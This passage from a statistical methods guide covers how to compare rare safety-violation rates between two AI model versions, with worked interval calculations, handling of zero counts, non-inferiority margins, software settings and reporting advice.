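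Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, simulated the coverage of several of these intervals for a single ratio. Their lowest control-group event rates were 5% and 15%, with 10 or 50 people per group. These rates are far higher than a typical violation rate, but the expected counts of 0.5 to 7.5 are the range that matters here. Adding 0.5 only when a count was zero gave the longest intervals, which were the most conservative in most settings. Always adding 1 gave the shortest intervals, but their coverage could drop sharply when the true ratio was very small or very large. The drops at small ratios, at least, occur because the lower limits are above 0.

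Wei and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, which adds 0.5 to both counts but slightly different amounts to the two sample sizes. In their simulations, it was less conservative than adding 0.5 only to zeros. With thousands of responses per version, its interval is practically identical to Walter's, so using it would not change the result for Example B.

The choice can affect published results. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 885 meta-analyses in *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials*, comparing a standard pooling method that adds a fixed constant with the same method without it, and with logistic regression. In about 30% of the meta-analyses, the odds ratio changed by a factor of at least 1.25 in either direction. A change of that size is hard to defend when it comes from a computational convenience, although this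 doesn't show that the constant reversed the reviews' conclusions.

Peto's method is an alternative that needs no constant. It compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if nothing had changed, and divides the difference by its variance to estimate the log odds ratio. Deeks and colleagues report that it was the least biased method in simulations with event rates below 1%, when the groups were similar in size and the effects were not exceptionally large.

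The second condition matters for a zero count. In Example B the new version has 0 violations, against 2.5 expected, with a variance of 1.25. The estimated log ratio is −2.5/1.25 = −2, which gives a ratio of 0.14 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.78. When the samples are equal and the new version has no violations, the estimate is −2 for any number of old violations, because the expected number and the variance grow in proportion. With 500 old violations, Peto's method would still give a ratio of 0.14, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.16.

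The conditional methods have neither problem. *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (Cunen and Hjort, 2026) combines trials using the binomial distribution of the new group's share, with the mid-P method's halving. It applies this approach to five trials of whether corticosteroids cause gastrointestinal bleeding, without needing to add anything to the data. Most of those trials had no events in at least one group.

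An evaluator can use the same approach to combine results from several prompt sets. Suppose a second set, again with equal sample sizes for the two versions, produces 2 violations in the old version and none in the new one. If the true ratio is the same on both sets, the evaluator can add the counts. With 7 violations in the old version and none in the new one, the mid-P upper limit falls from 0.82 to 0.53 and the exact limit from 1.09 to 0.69.

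### Why the prior matters most at zero

A Bayesian analysis also adds invented violations, but it doesn't then treat the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed, so it avoids the extreme limits of the adjusted log interval. Its limits still depend on how many violations the prior adds. Changing from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform one raises the upper limit for the ratio by 3% in Example A, but by 39% in Example B, from 0.61 to 0.85. In Example B, adding only 0.1 violations to each version gives an upper limit of 0.23, and the sceptical prior that adds 5 gives 1.39.

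The violations that the prior adds have more influence when none were observed. A uniform prior adds one violation, which raises a count of 4 to 5 but a count of 0 to 1. In Example B, the new version has no observed violations, so its estimated rate depends only on the added violation and the sample size.

The lower limit depends on the prior even more. The probability of the observed split is (1 + R)^(−5), which keeps increasing as R falls to 0, so the data give no reason to exclude any small ratio. The interval starts at 0.0001 with the Jeffreys prior and at 0.004 with the uniform prior, a 45-fold difference. Neither number is evidence that the new version still breaks the rule sometimes.

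Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the same sensitivity for a single rate. In their example, a standard contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. They tried priors that add equal numbers of invented reactions and non-reactions, from nearly 0 to 1 of each. The 95th percentile of the posterior ranged from close to zero to 1.8%. They conclude that priors meant to carry no information do carry some when the count is zero.

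Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on actual knowledge instead. For the contrast agent, they suggest Beta(0.042, 27.96). Its mean equals the old agent's rate, and it gives a 95% probability that the new rate is below five times the old one. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

The principle is sensible, but this prior, like the Beta(0.01, 9.99) prior in the previous section, puts most of its weight on rates close to zero. Before any patient has received the new agent, it gives a probability of about two thirds that the rate is below one in a million, compared with 1,500 in a million for the old agent. Few doctors would believe that, and the low upper bound depends heavily on that assumption.

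### When only the old version has none

The reverse case is a new version with violations that the old one did not show. With 0 in 5,000 for the old version and 5 in 5,000 for the new one, the observed ratio is infinite. Each limit is the reciprocal of one from Example B, so the ratio has a lower limit but no upper one:

| Method | Ratio, 0 old and 5 new violations |
|---|---|
| Koopman | 1.30 to infinity |
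| Mid-P | 1.22 to infinity |
| Exact conditional | 0.92 to infinity |
| Uniform prior | 1.18 to 240 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.6 to 10,700 |

The missing upper limit is correct because the old version's true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. The Bayesian upper limits come from the prior, as the lower limits did in Example B.

The interval for the difference is more useful here because both its limits are finite. Newcombe's interval is 0.4 to 23.4 per 10,000, and the score interval is 2.3 to 23.4. A developer can therefore report that the new version probably adds no more than about 23 violations per 10,000 responses, even though the data don't show how many times worse it is.

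With a single new violation, the ratio is almost uninformative. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had 1 violation on 300 election-related prompts. Compared with a model that had none on an equal number of prompts, the exact interval for the ratio starts at 0.026 and has no upper limit. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 3, with an interval of 0.12 to 74. The ratio would be 3 for any two samples of equal size with those counts, which a reader can't tell from the 3 alone. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, a meta-analysis of two skin drugs, gives the same arithmetic for 1 event against 0 and describes it as an artificial reduction from infinity to 3.

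### The rule of three

A zero count still gives an upper bound on a version's own violation rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in n responses is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Setting this to 5% gives np = −log(0.05) = 3.00. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 responses, the bound is 6 per 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, as long as n is above 30.

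The 3 in the rule of three comes from a one-sided exact 95% limit. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that no other popular frequentist method leads to it, and that only two of the common uninformative priors, including the uniform prior, agree with it. The one-sided 95% bound is 2.7/n with the Wilson method, 2.3/n with mid-P and 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. A two-sided exact 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error probability at the upper end, so its upper limit is 3.7/n.

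The rule also helps evaluators plan a test of one version. An evaluator needs 30,000 responses without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the version's violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. If there is one violation, the exact bound rises to 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 responses.

If the grader misses some violations, the bound applies only to the violations it would mark. Dividing that bound by the grader's sensitivity, the fraction of violations it catches, gives a bound on the true rate. If the grader catches a fifth of violations, a bound of 6 per 10,000 becomes 30 per 10,000. The division requires an estimate of sensitivity on that version's own violations, which is hard to get when the evaluator has found none.

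In Example B, the new version's upper bound of 6 per 10,000 is below the old version's observed rate of 10, but this doesn't prove an improvement because the old version's rate is uncertain too. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is 3.9 per 10,000, so both rates could be 5.

A high estimate of a rate can be the less cautious choice when it goes into another calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly conservative 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disease, compared with 5.3% using the posterior mean under their own prior.

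The same happens if a developer uses 3/n as the rate of an old version that had no violations. If the old version had 0 violations in 5,000 and the new version has 5 in 5,000, the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.7. This makes the new version look better than the data justify, because the old rate could be far lower than 3/5,000.

### When neither version has any

If both versions have no violations in 5,000 responses each, the data don't constrain the ratio of their rates. Conditional methods estimate the ratio from how the violations are split between the versions, so with no violations the interval runs from 0 to infinity. For example, if one version's rate were 1 in a million and the other's were 1 in 100,000, both would show no violations about 95% of the time. This is true whichever version has the higher rate, so the ratio could be 10 or 0.1.

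Methods that add violations still return finite limits:

| Method | Ratio with no violations in either version |
|---|---|
| Exact conditional, Koopman | 0 to infinity |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.0015 to 650 |
| Uniform prior | 0.026 to 39 |
| Sceptical prior (adds 5) | 0.27 to 3.7 |
| Adjusted log, adding 0.5 | 0.02 to 50 |
| Adjusted log, adding 1 | 0.06 to 16 |

All the finite limits come from the added violations and would be the same with 500 responses per version as with 5 million. The sceptical prior's range is exactly what it was before the evaluator collected any data. A reader could make the serious mistake of taking that interval as evidence that the two versions are similar.

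Unequal samples make these methods more misleading. If the old version has no violations in 50,000 responses and the new one has none in 5,000, adding 0.5 to each count gives an estimated ratio of 10, and the Jeffreys prior gives an 80% probability that the new version is worse. Deeks and colleagues warn against this inference because the investigators chose the sample sizes, which are not evidence of how often the event occurs. The constants that Sweeting and colleagues preferred for unbalanced trials would give a ratio of exactly 1, but that ratio also comes from the constants.

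Statisticians disagree about whether to include comparisons with zero violations in both versions when pooling several comparisons. Deeks and colleagues describe leaving them out as standard practice for ratios. Cunen and Hjort's model supports this if the true ratio is the same in every comparison, because a pair of zeros then adds nothing to the likelihood for the ratio.

Wei and colleagues suggest keeping studies with no events in either group. In a meta-analysis of physical distancing and coronavirus infections, 7 of 32 studies had no infections in either group, and including them changed the estimated average ratio. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* also argues for keeping such studies. In an extreme example, heparin's benefit in preventing non-fatal pulmonary embolism was no longer statistically significant once the trials with no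 events were included. But this analysis used added constants that give a trial with no events a ratio of exactly 1, so the constants, not observed events, pulled the average towards no effect.

The argument for including comparisons with no violations in either version is stronger for models that let rates and ratios vary between comparisons and don't require adding constants to the counts. Wei and colleagues found that one such model performed best when there were many studies. It estimates how the two groups' rates vary across studies, and a pair of low rates helps with that estimate. A developer who tracks twenty rules could fit such a model to all of them, but the resulting ratio would be an average over rules and would provide little information about the one rule that neither version broke.

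When neither version violates a rule, the difference is still informative. With n = 5,000 responses from each version, the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 and Yates's correction gives ±2 per 10,000, both of which are far too narrow. Newcombe's interval and the score interval are both ±3.84/n, or about ±7.7 per 10,000. If the smallest increase that matters to the developer is 10 per 10,000, finding no violations in either version is enough to rule it out. To rule out an increase of 1 per 10,000, the evaluator would need about 38,000 responses from each version, still with no violations.

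## Choosing an interval and reporting the result

The main intervals for the ratio in Example A all start near 0.1 and end between 0.96 and 1.10. They cover nearly the same range and differ only in whether they include "no change". The choice of method therefore matters most when a decision depends on one end of the interval, or when a version has very few violations. With more events, it hardly matters. For example, PSIAIMS's software guide, *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, compares groups with 36 events in 154 people and 12 in 77. Eight methods for the ratio give lower limits from 0.82 to 0.85 and upper limits from 2.62 to 2.84.

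### How the methods compare on coverage

Fagerland and colleagues judge an interval mainly by its coverage. They want it to be close to 95% over a wide range of true rates and accept an occasional small dip below that. If two intervals have similar coverage, they prefer the shorter one. Most of their exact calculations use groups of 10 to 40 people. They recommend

- Koopman's interval for the ratio, at any sample size;
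- Newcombe's interval for the difference, with more than 30 people per group;
- Agresti and Min's exact unconditional interval for the difference in smaller groups, and for both measures when coverage must never fall below 95%.

They also say the traditional methods become acceptable with at least 100 people per group for the Wald interval and at least 75 for Katz's. These rules fail badly for rare violations. Suppose the true rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000 and the evaluator grades 100 responses from each version. In 74% of such samples, neither version has any violations, so the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true difference. Its coverage is 26%. Katz's method needs at least one violation from each version, which happens in less than 2% of samples.

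The rules work in medicine because the events there are common. For their larger groups, Fagerland and colleagues show the coverage for a difference of 30 percentage points. At least one group then has a rate of 30% or more, so 40 people in that group produce at least 12 events on average. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs 12,000 responses for the same number. Laud concludes that the sample size for rare events should generally depend on the number of events, as it does in survival studies.

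For rare violations, the score interval seems a better choice than Newcombe's if the evaluator's software offers it. In the earlier comparison with 2 and 1 expected violations, its coverage was much closer to 95% than that of Newcombe's interval, which was too cautious. Fagerland and colleagues preferred Newcombe's interval because it copes slightly better with rates close to 0 or 1. The guide to ratesci objects that they had tested Mee's version of the score interval, which lacks Miettinen and Nurminen's sample-size factor. That objection matters little here because the factor makes no visible difference with thousands of responses.

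Fagerland and colleagues warn about using Koopman's interval when sample sizes are unequal and rates are small. Any developer with a long record for the old version and a few thousand responses from the new one is in this situation, and the mid-P and skewness-corrected intervals are safer for them.

When the two versions have equal sample sizes and equal true violation rates, a method's coverage depends only on which splits of the violations between them produce an interval that excludes a ratio of 1. The table gives the coverage for four violation totals.

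| Total violations | Koopman, mid-P and Jeffreys | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.8% | 100% |
| 16 | 92.3% | 97.9% |
| 17 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 93.5% | 96.7% |

When 16 violations split 12 to 4, the exact interval includes 1 but the other three intervals exclude it. That split accounts for the whole gap between 92.3% and 97.9%. With 17 violations, the intervals from all four methods exclude 1 for the same splits.

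These figures are for a fixed total, but the total varies between repeats of an evaluation, so the highs and lows in coverage average out. If each version has an expected count of 2.5, average coverage is 95.4% for Koopman's interval, 97.6% for the mid-P interval and 99.1% for the exact one. The 92.3% in the table is therefore no reason to reject the three approximate methods. The exact interval is too cautious even on average, especially when violations are few.

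### Whether coverage may fall below 95%

Statisticians disagree about whether an interval's coverage should reach the nominal level on average or at every possible pair of true rates. Santner and colleagues took the stricter view in a 2007 comparison of intervals for the difference between two rates. Fagerland and colleagues report that Santner's group rejected the score interval because its 90% version had coverage below 90% in nearly half of the cases the group studied.

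Newcombe and Nurminen (2011), in *In defence of score intervals for proportions and their differences*, replied that average coverage is the right standard and that the score interval's average is slightly above the nominal level. They also pointed out that Santner and colleagues had tested Mee's version, though that matters little with 20,000 responses. Their first argument is stronger, because a method whose coverage is right on average will be a little low in about half of all cases. A figure of "nearly half" is therefore normal for a well-calibrated interval, and the size of the shortfalls matters more than how often they occur.

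Laud agrees with Newcombe and Nurminen, arguing that most other areas of statistics control error rates only approximately because they rely on model assumptions. Similarly, in AI evaluations, an exact interval guarantees 95% coverage only if the violations are independent and the grader treats both versions alike. A few vulnerable prompts can hurt coverage more than the choice between Koopman's interval and the exact one.

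Agresti and Min note that some legal and regulatory uses require coverage of at least the nominal level, and that this guarantee is also useful to anyone who doesn't trust a large-sample approximation with little data. Fay and Hunsberger restrict most of their review to methods with guaranteed coverage, but warn that the word "exact" misleads people into expecting coverage of exactly 95%.

Average coverage suits a developer who compares twenty rules at every release, because it is close to the coverage the developer will get over hundreds of comparisons at many different true rates. Guaranteed coverage suits a regulator who has to rule on one claim about one model, because high coverage at other true rates does not help with that claim. The guarantee also protects against a developer who picks whichever approximate method gives the most favourable result.

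Debates about intervals usually concern the coverage of the whole interval, but safety claims often depend on only one end of it. *Confidence intervals for the difference between independent binomial proportions* (Laud and Dane, 2014) found that almost no approximate method divides its errors equally between the two ends, even in large samples. An interval with 95% coverage can have an upper limit that is too low 4% of the time and a lower limit that is too high 1% of the time. The only existing method that did well in the paper's comparison was Gart and Nam's, which includes a skewness correction.

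Unequal samples make the imbalance worse. Laud later measured the share of true rates at which the error at one end is close to 2.5% for the difference between two binomial rates, as he had for rate ratios. With groups of 150 and 50, the share was 98.9% for the skewness-corrected score interval, 49.1% for the ordinary score interval and 15.6% for the Wald interval. Most of the true rates were far higher than a violation rate, but the corrected method was also the most consistent for rates below 5%.

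### Choosing by purpose

For a general description of how the violation rate changed, a sensible default is to report the mid-P interval for the ratio and the score interval for the difference. The mid-P interval works with unequal sample sizes and zero counts, and its average coverage is close to 95% or a little above. It is also rare for one of the two intervals to include "no change" while the other excludes it. With equal sample sizes and up to 17 violations in total, this happens only when the violations split 4 to 0.

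A developer who wants to release a new version often needs to know only whether it is acceptably safe compared with the old one. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as a ratio of 1.25 between the new violation rate and the old one, and claims success only if the upper limit for the ratio is below that margin. The decision uses only the upper limit, which in a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit if the method controls the error at each end separately.

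The exact upper limits are 1.10 in Example A and 1.09 in Example B. Both are below 1.25, so the new version passes in both examples, although neither exact interval excludes "no change". If the developer had chosen a one-sided 95% limit in advance, the limits would be 0.94 and 0.82, and the developer could claim that the violation rate fell.

The exact conditional interval suits this kind of claim because an approximate upper limit can be too low when the old version has little data. Suppose the old version has an expected count of 4, the new version's rate is known almost perfectly, and the true ratio is exactly at the margin. Koopman's upper limit falls below the margin in 5.1% of samples, about twice the intended 2.5%. The exact, mid-P and skewness-corrected limits fall below it in 2.1%.

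Fagerland and colleagues advise against exact conditional intervals unless nothing else is available, because they can be extremely conservative. But the alternative they prefer, Agresti and Min's unconditional interval, can't support a one-sided claim at the 2.5% level, as explained earlier.

Unconditional methods can also give strange results, as two examples from Fay and Hunsberger show. In the first, an exact unconditional test compares 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7 and gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding one more observation to the second group raises the p-value whatever its result, to 0.051 after a success and 0.172 after a failure. In the second, a treatment fails in 76 of 170 patients and the control in 130 of 248. The one-sided p-value for the claim that the treatment's failure rate exceeds the control's by less than 2.5 percentage points is 0.0226. The p-value for the weaker claim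 of less than 2.6 points is higher, at 0.0239, although the first claim implies it. The conditional limit for the ratio avoids this second problem because a larger margin always gives a smaller p-value.

Tight margins require a lot of data. The planning formula from the section on the exact interval also works here, with the margin as the value to exclude and a true ratio of 1. The table gives the number of violations needed for an 80% chance of excluding the margin, and the number of responses needed per version if both violation rates are 1 in 1,000.

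| Margin for the ratio | Total violations needed | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 33,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 95,000 |
| 1.25 | 630 | 315,000 |

As before, the exact interval needs slightly more, and violations that are ten times rarer need ten times as many responses.

A margin for the difference takes fewer responses to meet as violations become rarer. To show that the new version adds fewer than 5 violations per 10,000 responses, the developer needs about 65,000 responses per version if the true rates are 1 in 1,000, and roughly 15,000 if they are 1 in 10,000. A margin for the difference makes sense if the developer cares about the number of people affected. However, a margin of 5 per 10,000 would allow a violation with a rate of 1 in 10,000 to become six times as common, so very rare and serious violations need a smaller margin.

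When the required sample is too large, an evaluator can sample more heavily from prompts that are likely to fail and give those responses less weight in the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for mathematics problems generated from templates, where a small set of inputs causes most of a model's errors. On one template, the method needed 156 times fewer responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than uniform sampling for the same precision. Ordinary prompts are much harder to search than templates with a few changing numbers, so the gain for safety violations could be far smaller. Because the responses have unequal weights, the intervals for simple counts no longer apply.

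If the developer has to choose between releasing and waiting, a Bayesian analysis can take into account how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing a version whose violation rate is more than 1.25 times the old rate would be 20 times as bad as holding back a good version. The developer should then release if the probability of such an increase is below 1/21, or 4.8%. With a uniform prior, the probability is 0.8% in both examples. With the sceptical prior that adds 5 violations to each version, it is 1.5% in Example A and 3.9% in Example B. The developer should therefore release under either prior, and knowing this is more useful than knowing either probability alone.

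Laud found that uniform priors give poor coverage at each end of the interval and recommends the Jeffreys prior when the analyst wants a vague one. This matters if the developer also claims 95% coverage for the credible interval. For the decision itself, the developer should justify the cost ratio and the prior, and write both down before seeing the counts.

### Software settings

Common software often defaults to an interval that Fagerland and colleagues advise against for small samples. In the Python library statsmodels, `confint_proportions_2indep` defaults to Newcombe's interval for the difference and the adjusted log interval for the ratio. Its documentation cites the paper by Fagerland and colleagues, but they recommend the adjusted log interval only for samples of at least 75, and even that threshold is too low when violations are rare. The default interval for the ratio is 0.12 to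 1.06 in Example A and 0.005 to 1.64 in Example B.

Setting `compare='ratio'` and `method='score'` selects the score interval, which is the same as Koopman's except for the negligible sample-size factor. For the difference, the evaluator needs `compare='diff'` with the same method. The new version's counts must come first, because the function divides the first rate by the second. The documentation describes the function as experimental, with defaults that may change, so the evaluator should set the method explicitly.

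According to DescTools' *Confidence Intervals for the Ratio of Binomial Proportions*, the R function `BinomRatioCI` uses Katz's interval unless the evaluator sets `method="koopman"`, and zero counts generally need special handling. The function can also give one-sided limits, but the labels are easy to confuse. `sides="left"` gives a lower limit because it corresponds to the hypothesis that the ratio is greater than some value. A developer who wants to show that the new version is no worse needs the upper limit, which `sides="right"` gives.

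Of the seven R packages that PSIAIMS compares, only ratesci offers the skewness-corrected interval. The call is `scasci(x1=4, n1=10000, x2=12, n2=10000, contrast="RR", distrib="poi")`. An optional `cc` argument makes the interval more conservative, for users who want coverage to stay above 95%. In Laud's calculations, even half the usual adjustment (`cc=0.25`) kept two-sided coverage above the nominal level for more than 99.5% of the true rates he tested. The package's manual, *Confidence Intervals and Tests for Comparisons of Binomial Proportions or Poisson Rates* (2026), also lists intervals for paired data, which suit two versions that answered the same prompts.

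Any spreadsheet can calculate the exact conditional interval. The limits for the new version's share are the 2.5% point of a Beta(x_new, x_old + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(x_new + 1, x_old) distribution. For Example A, `BETA.INV(0.975, 5, 12)` gives the upper limit for the share, 0.524, which the evaluator converts to a ratio as before. If a count is zero, one of these distributions doesn't exist, so the lower limit is set to 0 if the new version has no violations, and the upper limit to 1 if the old version has none. The exactci package for R has an option for the mid-P version.

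Some evaluators also want an interval for each version's own rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* scored methods for this on coverage and width combined, and the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals did best on simulated pass-or-fail results. Checking whether the two versions' intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether their rates differ.

### Many rules and many releases

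A 95% interval misses the true value in up to 5% of comparisons, so a developer who makes many comparisons should expect some false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks twenty rules, each version has an expected count of 2.5 violations for every rule, and none of the true rates has changed. Koopman's interval excludes a ratio of 1 for an average of 4.6% of the rules, or about 0.9 rules per release. If the rules are independent, 61% of releases have at least one false alarm. The exact interval excludes 1 for only 0.9% of the rules on average, and 16% of releases have at least one false alarm.

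*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models detect money laundering, compares two ways of prompting seven models on two datasets, which makes 14 comparisons. Only one interval excludes zero, and the paper states that the intervals' coverage applies to each comparison separately. With 14 independent comparisons and exactly 95% coverage, at least one interval would exclude zero 51% of the time even if the choice of prompt made no difference. The paper's intervals are conservative, so the true figure is lower, but one interval that excludes zero is still weak evidence of a difference. The paper also notes that the other 13 intervals don't show that the two kinds of prompt are equivalent.

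The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of comparisons. With twenty rules, each interval has an error rate of 0.25%, or a nominal level of 99.75%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the rules are independent, as long as each interval reaches its nominal level. The correction makes the intervals considerably wider. Koopman's interval for Example A becomes 0.07 to 1.61. If the new version has no violations, the exact interval excludes 1 only when the old version has at least 10, compared with 6 without the correction.

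Wider intervals reduce false alarms but miss more real regressions, and for a safety evaluation a missed regression may well be worse. A developer can instead use ordinary 95% intervals as a first screen and then test the flagged rules again on fresh prompts. In the example with twenty rules, a false alarm from Koopman's interval would recur in the same direction only 2.3% of the time. The fresh sample also gives a less biased estimate of the change. The screen tends to flag rules where chance exaggerated the change, so the ratio from the first sample is usually too far from 1.

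A screen still needs enough data to detect the regressions that matter. For a rule with 2.5 expected violations per version, even a doubling of the rate would usually go unnoticed. The developer can choose the few most serious rules in advance, give them larger samples, and treat the rest as exploratory.

If each release is compared only with the one before it, small increases in the violation rate can compound. With a limit of 1.25 times the previous version's rate, five successive releases could each be 25% worse, and the fifth would have about three times the original rate (1.25⁵ = 3.05). A developer can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed reference version, which must remain available so that the evaluator can run it on the current prompts with the current grader.

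### What to publish

The most useful numbers to publish are the two violation counts and the two sample sizes. With these, a reader can calculate any of the simple intervals, use a different confidence level, or combine the result with another evaluation. A reader can't do all this with an interval alone, and can do even less with a percentage change.

The developer should also give both the ratio and the difference, each with an interval, and name the method and the level. Writing only "95% confidence interval" is not enough, because the upper limit in Example B can be 0.77 or 1.64 depending on the software setting. If the claim is one-sided, the developer should state the margin and when it was chosen. The developer should also state how many rules it compared, including those that showed no change, because readers can't otherwise judge how surprising the reported changes are. If both versions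 answered the same prompts, the developer should also report the number of prompts on which both failed.

The wording should describe the range of plausible changes, since a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" would depend on the method in Example A. A suitable statement would be:

> The new version broke the rule in 4 of 10,000 responses and the old version in 12 of 10,000. The rate ratio is 0.33 (95% mid-P interval 0.09 to 1.00), and the difference is −8 per 10,000 (95% score interval −17.4 to −0.2). The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 90% to little or no change, and a large increase is unlikely.

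The second sentence would still be accurate with Katz's interval, which ends at 1.03, or the exact interval, which ends at 1.10. It also doesn't present a limit of 0.996 as proof of an improvement.

For Example B, the statement should avoid suggesting that the new version never breaks the rule:

> The new version broke the rule in none of 5,000 responses and the old version in 5 of 5,000. The rate probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The 95% mid-P interval for the rate ratio is 0 to 0.82, and the exact interval is 0 to 1.09. The new version's rate could be as high as 6 per 10,000 (one-sided 95% limit).

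Both intervals for the ratio are worth reporting here, because their upper limits differ by more than in Example A and a reader who saw only one could be too confident in either direction.
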